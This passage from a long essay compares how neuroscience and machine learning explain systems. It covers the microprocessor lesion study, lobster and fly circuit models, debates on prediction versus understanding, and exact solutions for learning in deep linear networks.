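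LeCun's examples are therefore a good reason not to make engineers wait for a general theory. But they give little reason to delay explaining existing machines, since Watt's explanation proved useful sixty years before Carnot's theory.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for work closer to Watt's. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let experts pass on what they knew, because newcomers had to learn about whole systems at once instead of small building blocks. He said that the problem was not a lack of theory and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He also accepted that "alchemical" work speeds the field up. By this point he and LeCun disagreed mainly about tone and emphasis.

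Both were talking about why training methods work. Even a complete answer to that question would not explain how a particular trained network recognises a cat, so the exchange gives only indirect support for studying networks as neuroscientists study brains.

### A journal that rewarded explanation

If explanations are rare because researchers get no credit for them, a journal that publishes them should make them more common. *Distill*, an online journal announced in March 2017 (Nielsen, 2017), published articles that combined text with code, data and diagrams that readers could operate. Its founders believed that many institutions did not treat good explanations as real scientific publications, and that a peer-reviewed journal would let authors earn ordinary academic credit for them. In 2020 *Distill* published some of the first work on circuits inside trained networks.

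After a little more than a year, the journal Distill (2018) reported over a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, which would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals on that measure. The editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because they had published only 12 papers and a high average is easier to maintain with so few. The editors, who were volunteers with other jobs, were also spending 20 to 80 hours helping authors with a single article.

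In July 2021 the editors suspended Distill. Distill (2021) explained that they no longer believed in the original plan, because more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and a journal had not changed the minds of more conservative ones. The editors had also come to think that credit was not the main obstacle, because articles of this kind took a great deal of work and few people had both the scientific and the design skills to produce them.

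Running Distill as a journal made some of these problems worse. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article then had to decide whether to reject it. The editors were among the few people who enjoyed writing such articles, but they held back some of their own because critics saw a kind of corruption when the journal published them. Several volunteers burned out. The editors concluded that most authors would do better publishing on their own websites, and Distill is still closed to submissions.

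The journal offered publication, readers and citations but still received few articles that met its standards, which is evidence against the simplest version of the incentive argument. But a single small journal could not change how universities hire or how the large conferences choose papers. Much of the effort behind its articles also went into interactive diagrams and polished writing. One of the articles the editors were proudest of explained momentum, a standard training technique, and did not investigate a trained network. A researcher can investigate how a network works and report the findings in a plain document, which takes less time than the journal's articles did.

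### The same complaint in 2026

In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) makes much the same complaint as Lipton and Steinhardt did eight years earlier. He argues that most research on neural networks is either engineering aimed at benchmark scores or theory about idealised networks that may not apply to real ones. He thinks researchers of both kinds neglect to ask what we should expect to see if an idea about a mechanism is right.

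He proposes that researchers judge an idea by its "signature", a pattern that should appear in real networks if the idea is correct. One of his examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two examples:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

The label is blended in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". This is meant to teach the network to behave roughly linearly between examples. If it does, the network's scores for the two labels should change steadily as the blending proportion λ goes from 0 to 1. Researchers can test this prediction on a real network, and if it fails, a higher benchmark score would not rescue the explanation.

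Diaz-Rodriguez also points out that benchmark results can be fragile. Part of the reason is ordinary sampling error. If a method gets a proportion p of n test questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so a lead of half a point may be luck. Training the same network from different random weights adds more variation, and some work shows that this variation can be larger than the improvements that papers report.

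Diaz-Rodriguez's paper is an argument, not a measurement of whether habits have changed, and its main case study is hypothetical, including the results. In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt complained that too many papers lacked ablation studies, whereas Diaz-Rodriguez complains that reviewers now demand exhaustive ones, which favours laboratories with plenty of computing power. If both are right, reviewers began to demand more evidence of which parts of a method improve the score, but did not ask much more often how the method works.

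Diaz-Rodriguez discusses several replies, including the view of many researchers that benchmarks are imperfect but indispensable for coordinating a large field. Others worry that researchers will unintentionally design targeted experiments that confirm the explanation they prefer, which is harder to do with a public test. He answers that researchers can state the signature they expect in advance and include control cases where it should not appear. These precautions would help only if reviewers enforced them.

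### Neuroscience's own bad incentives

The brain already works, so neuroscientists do not compete to build one that sees better, and a paper in basic neuroscience has to offer some finding about how the brain works. If benchmarks were the main reason for poor explanations in machine learning, we might expect neuroscience to have avoided the problem.

In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues published a study of statistical power in neuroscience, meaning the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. They used 49 meta-analyses from 2011, covering 730 studies, and took each meta-analysis's combined result as an estimate of the true effect. The median power was 21%, compared with the 80% researchers usually aim for.

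Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose scientists test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, and each test of a false idea has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 80% power, they detect 16 of the true ideas and get 4 false alarms, so 80% of their positive results are right. With 20% power, they detect only 4 true ideas and get the same 4 false alarms, so only half of their positive results are right. The true effects they find will also tend to look larger than they are, because a small study can only detect an effect that looks large in its sample.

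Button and colleagues partly blame incentives. Small studies are cheap, and journals prefer new and positive findings, so a scientist may do better with several small studies than with one large one. When Camilla Nord and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2017, they found that power varied widely around the median, with some groups of studies having high power and others very little.

Researchers who study trained networks can avoid this problem more easily, because running a network on another thousand inputs costs far less than testing another thousand animals or patients. But they are just as exposed to the preference for striking results. Melis and colleagues could overturn a series of claims about language models because the papers that made them had reported scores on shared tests. A mistaken explanation of a network is harder to overturn unless the researchers who proposed it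 have said what result would count against it.

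## Neuroscience's methods tried on systems already understood, and what they have achieved on brains

Neuroscientists who explain part of a brain wrongly may not find out for decades, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare theirs with. Researchers can test neuroscience's methods on a machine that people designed and understand. If the methods recover what the designers know, that is some reason to trust them on brains, and perhaps on trained networks.

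### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) proposed a test of this kind for his own field. He studied how cells kill themselves, and was puzzled that biologists seemed to understand such processes less as they collected more facts. They had published more than 23,000 papers on one protein, p53, yet its role only seemed more mysterious. He imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

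They would first get many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. One laboratory would find a wire whose removal stopped the music, discover that it connected a long metal rod to the rest of the radio, and name the rod the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that some radios needed a graphite object instead, and the two groups would argue until someone found a switch that selected between the rod and the graphite object. These findings would all be true, but they wouldn't explain how a radio turns radio waves into sound.

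The biologists could still repair the radio if a part had burnt out, because they could see the damage. They would probably fail if every part was intact but some were out of tune, because tuning does not show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought that engineers do better because they share an exact language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so an engineer can calculate what the radio will do. Biologists' diagrams, which put the protein being studied in the middle with arrows in all directions, rarely allow any calculation.

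Lazebnik's biologists were imaginary, so he could decide how foolish they were. Fifteen years later, two neuroscientists tried something similar with real data.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon, worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and simulated the chip accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

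Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. The part that adds numbers is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. So Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like.

They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game could still draw its first frame.

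| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games fail to start | 200 | 6% |
| One game fails to start | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

Each of the 186 transistors whose lesions stopped only one game does a tiny part of some general operation, such as addition, so a neuroscientist who called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. A lesion probably stops only one game because the other two don't need the affected operation before their first frame. If Jonas and Kording had included a fourth game, some of the 186 lesions would probably have stopped it too. The 1,565 transistors whose lesions were harmless may still be useful, because a game may need them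 after its first frame, and forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it was already on whenever it mattered.

These lesions are interventions, which Craver considers better evidence than passive recording, and the direct results are correct. Donkey Kong does fail to start when one of those transistors is stuck. The mistake is to infer what a part is for from what fails when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation. That is very hard to arrange in an animal, because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement.

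Jonas and Kording next measured tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity changes with some property of the world, such as the angle of a line. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A few transistors spiked much more at a particular brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game, and the picture changes at the same time.

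Correlations were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had almost unrelated activity, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about the activity of the group. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in brains and often hope to learn from it how cells interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, although these were by-products of the computation.

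Jonas and Kording then tried to find out which regions influence which others. Granger causality is a method that predicts a signal Y from its own past, then adds the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + …

If the X terms improve the prediction, researchers take this as a sign that X influences Y. On the chip, the method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't know the chip's design could not have separated the true findings from the false ones.

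Dimensionality reduction compresses many recordings into a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some matched the chip's clock, which keeps its operations in step, and another matched the signal for reading or writing memory. Both the clock and the memory signal are important to the chip, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

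An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections in the wiring diagram found several "types", some of which did have distinct roles, such as storing a value between ticks of the clock. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups did not come close to explaining how the chip works. The diagram was still essential to the study, because nobody could have simulated the chip without it.

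### The brain is not a processor

Jonas and Kording themselves raised the objection that the 6502 is unlike a brain. A few engineers designed the processor in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Brains are also slower, far more parallel and partly random, and a typical biological neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette disputes the whole comparison between evolution and programming.

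The most important difference between the chip and a brain, for the lesion result, is where the behaviour comes from. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, and the same chip can run any other program written for it, so there was never much reason to expect part of the chip to be specific to Donkey Kong. An animal's skills depend heavily on the connections between its cells, and damaging those connections may well affect one skill more than others. A trained network is more like a brain in this way, because its weights hold what it has learned.

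Jonas and Kording also used each method fairly mechanically, and described their study as a check on naive use. A good experimenter who found a "Donkey Kong transistor" would design another experiment to find out what it did.

These objections weaken the suggestion that neuroscience's methods are no more meaningful on brains than on chips, and a study of one chip cannot establish it. But the objections don't change the fact that the chip had sharply tuned parts, rhythms and a few dominant signals, or that the usual interpretations of these findings would have been wrong. Finding the same things in a brain is therefore not enough to support those interpretations.

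A tuning curve can be a good clue to an algorithm, but the experimenter needs some other reason to read it that way. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can limit which algorithms a brain uses and also shape the tuning of single cells, so that the tuning reveals the algorithm. One of its examples is the "simple" and "complex" cells of the visual cortex, which helped people understand convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images. However, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews experiments on trained networks in which sharp tuning mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and sometimes went with worse performance.

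### One rhythm from many circuits

Even a perfect description of what a circuit does may not reveal how it is built. The best-known example comes from the lobster, where a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity that drives stomach muscles. Pacemaker cells fire a burst, which silences two other kinds of cell, LP and PY. LP then recovers and fires, followed by PY, and the cycle repeats.

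Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model cells and seven connections. Four of the connections could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Every combination together makes

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits.

Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which required a simulated rhythm to fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms even though the connections and cell properties that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold.

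A neuroscientist therefore could not work out the connection strengths from the rhythm alone. Averaging over animals could also mislead, because the average of several working circuits may not itself work. But the settings still mattered, since almost 98% of them failed the stricter test. The connection from LP to PY was weak in nearly every successful circuit, as it is in real lobsters.

The simulation left out two types of cell and tested each circuit in only one condition. Prinz and colleagues noted that lobsters' circuits must also work when chemicals in the nervous system change their properties, which may rule out more combinations. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that experimenters can also reveal differences between circuits that seem identical by disturbing them, for instance by injecting current. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to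 changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* applies this approach to 100 models with different settings but similar rhythms. The rhythm survived changes to the connections better than changes to the cells' own properties.

The rhythm can still be explained. A pacemaker silences two followers, which then recover at different speeds. This account describes a mechanism in Craver's sense, and it applies to circuits with very different parameter values. This fits Ross's argument that an explanation sometimes works by showing which details don't matter.

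### Wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly

Mapping every connection in a nervous system is much more ambitious than studying the tiny lobster circuit. The first such map, called a connectome, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the project took 15 years. John White and colleagues published the map in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one cell releases a chemical that affects another), 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which join cells electrically.

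Forty years later, nobody can explain all of the worm's behaviour from this map. One difficulty was that the original map had gaps, especially in the nerve cord. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which set out to improve the map, warned that knowing the wiring was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be enough.

A direct test supported that warning. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. The signals they measured across 23,433 pairs of neurons differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Experiments on mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses and so don't appear in a wiring diagram. Researchers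 have had more success with parts of the system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, covers a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards.

The fruit fly has given better results, even though its brain is far larger. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons from a connectome. Each has a voltage v that leaks away unless input tops it up, much like the activity in the eye-movement model:

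τ dv/dt = −v + input

When a cell's voltage v reaches a threshold, the cell fires and v resets. Each time the cell fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every cell it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Shiu and colleagues took the model's numbers from the connectome and earlier work, except for one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse.

Shiu and colleagues concentrated on feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Activating the simulated sugar sensors made MN9 fire every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

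They then activated 106 types of cell one by one, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of them did make the flies extend the proboscis. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This slightly overstates its success, because most types have no effect, and always predicting "no effect" would be right for 92 of them, or 87%. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false positive.

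Shiu and colleagues suggest reasons for some of the failures. They think a cell type called Phantom may work by inhibiting cells that normally inhibit feeding. In the model, every cell is silent until something activates it, so there is no activity for inhibition to reduce. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. Interfering with a gene that Usnea cells need to make these chemicals had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells.

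*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 172,433 cells in the brain and nerve cord. The researchers kept Shiu and colleagues' parameters and chose 15 pathways whose effects in real flies were already known. Before each test, they wrote down what would count as success. Seven pathways passed. Sugar activated MN9, bitter tastes suppressed that response, and cells that detect approaching objects activated the neuron for an emergency take-off. The other successes involved steering and grooming. Several of the remaining pathways failed because of problems that the wiring diagram could not have corrected. For example, the take-off neuron drives its muscle partly through an electrical connection missing from the connectome, and the pathway worked once the researchers added it by hand.

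Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body and placed it among walls and odour sources. The simulated flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% when the researchers rewired the network but kept each cell's number of connections. This is strong evidence that the particular wiring matters, but weaker evidence that the model works as a fly does, because the researchers wrote the rules that turn odours into activity and activity into steps. The simulated fly also turned the opposite way from a real one when they activated steering cells on one side.

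We can therefore place some trust in the fly models' predictions, partly because the models' makers checked them with interventions. But a simulation of 127,000 cells is too complex for anyone to follow as an explanation. Researchers get an explanation they can follow when they use the feeding model to find a small circuit. Shiu and colleagues, for instance, narrowed the sugar response down to 47 cells that could trigger feeding, 14 of which were also necessary in the simulation.

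### Neuroscience's turn to prediction

Some neuroscientists have moved towards judging models by prediction alone. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes this as an exchange between two fields, in which neuroscience has borrowed prediction from machine learning while interpretability researchers have borrowed causal explanation from neuroscience. Its main example is Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict recordings from brains. In a typical test of this kind, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, and fit each biological neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations:

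response ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

They use some of the images to fit the weights and the rest to score the predictions. A related project is to build "foundation models" of neural activity, large networks trained on huge collections of brain recordings and judged by how well they predict new recordings.

This is the benchmark system that machine learning adopted after 2012, with similar advantages. But *Trading places* argues that a model can score well by using correlations that are not causal, like the one between levodopa's side effects and its benefits. It adds that even predictions that hold up under intervention do not reveal a mechanism, and that to find one, researchers also have to measure and manipulate the parts to see which relationships survive which changes.

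The benchmark could include interventions, so that models must predict what happens when an experimenter silences a group of cells. That would address the complaint about correlations, and a model that passed would be a valuable substitute for an animal. But McCloskey's complaint about reading networks would remain, because researchers could have an excellent predictor and still not know how it works.

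Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin generated artificial data from a system they knew completely and fitted flexible models to the data, as Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) reports. Some of the best predictors were among the models furthest from the true system, with features it lacked. Engel and Genkin then fitted models to separate samples of the data and kept only the features that the models shared, reasoning that noise differs between samples but real features do not. This identified the correct system. On real recordings, the method gave similar models for each sample, which is encouraging, although nobody knows the true system to check them against.

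### Does better prediction cost understanding?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists who want better predictions have to give up some understanding. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, discusses decoders, programs that read activity from the part of the brain that controls movement and use it to move a cursor or a robotic arm. An early decoder, from 1986, assumes that each cell has a preferred direction θ₀ and fires less as the intended direction θ moves away from it:

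firing rate = b + k cos(θ − θ₀)

To decode a movement, the program draws an arrow for each cell and adds up the arrows. Each arrow points in the cell's preferred direction, and its length depends on how far the cell is firing above its baseline b. Suppose one cell prefers right and another prefers up. If their arrows are equally long, the decoded movement is 45 degrees above horizontal. If the "right" cell's arrow becomes twice as long, the angle falls to about 27 degrees.

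Anyone can see roughly what this decoder will do without calculating, so it passes the test of intelligibility that Chirimuuta takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Scientists now think the model is wrong about the shape of the curve and the distribution of preferred directions. The decoder worked anyway, partly because the brain adjusts to its errors. Later decoders based on recurrent networks predict movement more accurately, but they are nonlinear and hard to understand. Chirimuuta argues that writing out all their equations would not help much, because there would be too many terms to grasp.

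Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that the more accurate model may be harder to understand, but deny that this makes the brain harder to understand. Neuroscientists use models as a means to understand the brain, and a complicated model that takes years to analyse could teach them more about it than a simple one they grasp at once. They also separate two reasons why a trained network is opaque: nobody wrote down how it works, and the explanation may be complicated. Researchers can deal with the first problem by analysing the network after training. The explanation they find may still be complicated, but neuroscientists can combine it with what they know from other experiments.

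I think the reply succeeds against the claim that there must be a trade-off. 

This approach works only if researchers can analyse the networks they use. A neuroscientist who adopts an accurate network without analysing it gains only a predictor. Even after a full analysis, researchers would have to establish that the brain works the same way, and Engel and Genkin's result shows that they cannot assume it does. Crook and Kästner's position therefore gives neuroscientists their own reason to want interpretability research to succeed.

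### What full access to a network changes

Researchers can record and change every part of a trained network, which Lindsay points out no one can do even with the worm. They can also intervene during training, which would be like altering an animal's development. Exact copies are easy to make, so one copy can serve as the control for another, and an experiment that damages one copy leaves the others intact.

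These advantages deal with some of the difficulties that neuroscientists face, but not all of them.

| Difficulty | Does full access remove it? |
|---|---|
| The wiring diagram leaves out some signals, as in the worm and the fly | Yes. The weights and the functions of the neurons determine every interaction. |
| Recordings are noisy and animals are few | Mostly. Researchers can repeat a run exactly and test as many inputs as they can afford. |
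| A brain reorganises itself after damage | Yes, as long as the researcher keeps the weights fixed. |
| The same behaviour can come from different settings, as in the lobster | Partly. Researchers can read the settings of one network, but another network may do the same task differently. |
| A task involves many operations at once | Partly. Researchers can design any input they like, but they have to guess which inputs will isolate an operation. |
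| A part seems to have a role that it doesn't have | No. Jonas and Kording had full access to the chip, and its transistors still looked specialised for games. |
| A model predicts well but nobody can follow it | No. A trained network usually starts out in this condition. |

When neuroscientists cannot explain a result, they often appeal to an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay notes that researchers cannot do this with an artificial network, because they have full access to it, so a failure to explain one must come from the methods of analysis or the network's complexity. *Trading places* suggests the problem is serious, and cites proofs and experiments on artificial networks in which the search for circuits became unmanageable or interventions gave misleading results.

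Unlike the 6502, a trained network has no designer who knows how it works. Lindsay considers this an advantage in a test of methods, because researchers who know the answer can steer towards it without noticing. She proposes using a method to form a hypothesis about the network, working out what the hypothesis predicts for an experiment that nobody has run, and then running it. The "Donkey Kong transistor" would fail such a test as soon as someone tried another game that needed the same transistor. Lindsay expects a network to have some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activations, though not necessarily a simple one. If extensive work on artificial networks failed to find such a description, she thinks neuroscientists would have to consider whether brains lack one too.

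## 2019 to 2026: explaining how a network learns instead of what it has learned

Even if a trained network has the shorter description that Lindsay expects, that description could be far too long for anyone to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, thought this likely for any network that does something as complicated as recognising objects. They proposed explaining how such a network learns instead of what it has learned. Engineers can define the network and its training in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how the network uses them to distinguish a cat from a dog.

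### Why a trained network may have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found similar rules for Go, although people have long tried to put the game into instruction books. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves with 100 sensible options at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, reasonable games. A rule that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. A short list of rules therefore leaves out most of what a strong player knows.

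They think recognising objects is more like Go, because most of the information in the weights comes from the world, and the world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact. People know such facts about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Engineers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet could not easily reduce them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still could not interpret the compressed versions.

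Lillicrap and Kording expect good models of the simple parts of the world, and give the example of a reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. If they are right, neuroscientists' success with eye movements is a poor guide to how well they will explain the rest of the brain.

They apply the same reasoning to the whole brain. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits. Thompson mentions a figure of 100 trillion synapses, so storing even one bit per synapse would take more than 16,000 times as much information. Genes cannot specify each connection, but they can specify how the brain grows and learns, which may be simple enough to understand.

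The training code is short partly because it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this, and divide the description of a network into compact principles and data that nobody can summarise. But without the data, the principles describe how networks of this kind come about and not any particular network.

An explanation also does not have to cover everything a system does. Thompson points out that explanations are about particular phenomena, so "explaining the brain" is shorthand for many separate explanations. Even if a network has no short description, one of its mistakes could have a short explanation. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and they encourage researchers to try because it must be far easier than understanding a brain.

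### The same advice for neuroscience

Blake Richards and a large group of colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, made a similar proposal to neuroscientists in 2019. Engineers specify a network's architecture, its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule (how the weights change). Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists would make faster progress if they looked for the brain's versions of these. A neuroscientist who finds cells with strange responses could then ask which objective and learning rule would produce those responses. Zipser and Andersen's network, whose neurons came to resemble cells in the monkey's parietal cortex, was an early example of this approach.

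*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) compares learning to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any grasp of the principles involved. It suggests that the brain may learn similarly, by adjusting a huge number of connections until its responses fit the world. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* presents its simulations as evidence that this is a workable way to learn to see. It describes such models as complex because they have millions of adjustable numbers, but simple because one fitting process sets them all. The simulations do not establish that a chick's brain works this way.

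The comparison with evolution also shows that explaining how a network learns does not explain how the trained network works. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but physiologists still had to find out how a heart pumps blood.

Applying the proposal back to machine learning raises another difficulty. Finding the brain's learning rule would be a major discovery, but researchers who train an artificial network already know its learning rule because they programmed it, so stating the rule explains nothing new. The hard part is working out what the rule will do with a given set of data.

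### A network whose learning can be solved exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, did this for deep linear networks. These are very simple networks in which neurons don't apply the function f, so each one just outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The hidden layer adds nothing to what such a network can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, but it greatly changes how the network learns.

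*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move, and each item has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard algebraic method, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another flowers from trees. Each has a strength s, which is larger for patterns that account for more of the data.

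Consider one pattern. Let a be the strength of its connection into the hidden layer, and b the strength of its connection from there to the output. The network has learned the pattern when ab equals s. Training reduces the error ½(s − ab)², which gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each connection changes at a rate that depends on the other, because a change in a affects the output only through b. If both start at the same small value, they stay equal, and the product u = ab follows

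τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is close to zero. It speeds up as u grows, then slows again as u approaches s, so a graph of u against time is S-shaped. The time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a later value u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The strength s is in the denominator, so the network learns stronger patterns sooner. Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both.

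| Strength of the pattern | Time to reach 10% of s | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ |
| s = 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

When the network has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 1.4% of the weak one. It therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell birds from fish, as young children seem to do.

The same mathematics explains why a network can make mistakes that are not in its training data. Partway through training, the network has learned what animals have in common but not the weaker pattern of how birds differ from fish, so it begins to predict that salmon can fly. It stops once it learns the weaker pattern. Children also make mistakes that nobody taught them, such as believing that worms have bones.

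The solution also answers the what-if questions that Woodward expects an explanation to answer. If a pattern were stronger in the data, the network would learn it sooner. If the network had no hidden layer, the order would almost disappear. Starting from near zero, both patterns in the table would reach 50% after about 0.69τ, and the network would never predict that salmon can fly.

The exact solution requires inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and starting weights arranged so that the patterns do not interfere. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was still a good approximation when the weights started small and random, and that a nonlinear network learned one task in much the same order. They warned that this resemblance probably depends on the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses the same mathematics to study networks whose neurons turn negative totals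 into zero, by working out how linear modules would learn. But linear networks cannot do most of what makes trained networks interesting, and Saxe and colleagues say their model covers very little of how people handle meaning.

### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these are beginning to form a theory. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how training moves a network's weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They want a mathematical theory whose predictions experiments could refute. Most predictions would concern totals and averages, such as the error over many examples, because tracking billions of individual weights is infeasible.

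One of their examples concerns the learning rate, η. Take a single weight w with error ½hw², where h measures how sharply the error curves. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 25 would multiply w by −1.5 at each step. When researchers train real networks on all the training data at each step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Training doesn't diverge at that point because the overshooting pushes the weights towards places where the error curves less. Theorists can't yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

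The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a huge network takes a lot of computation. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and found a way to scale the weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same as width grows. Engineers can now tune a small network and use the same setting for a large one.

The same line of work showed that a network can reduce its error without learning any features. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, the weights of its neurons grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the error still fell. The theory explains why looking for learned features in the second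 case would be futile.

The best-known regularity is the scaling law. Within a family of networks, the error on new data falls in a predictable way as the number of weights N grows, roughly as

error ≈ C × N^(−α)

Similar formulas hold for the amounts of data and computation. Companies use them to plan training runs, but nobody can reliably work out the exponent α from the data and the architecture. In this respect scaling laws are like Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the membrane, which gave accurate predictions before anyone knew about ion channels.

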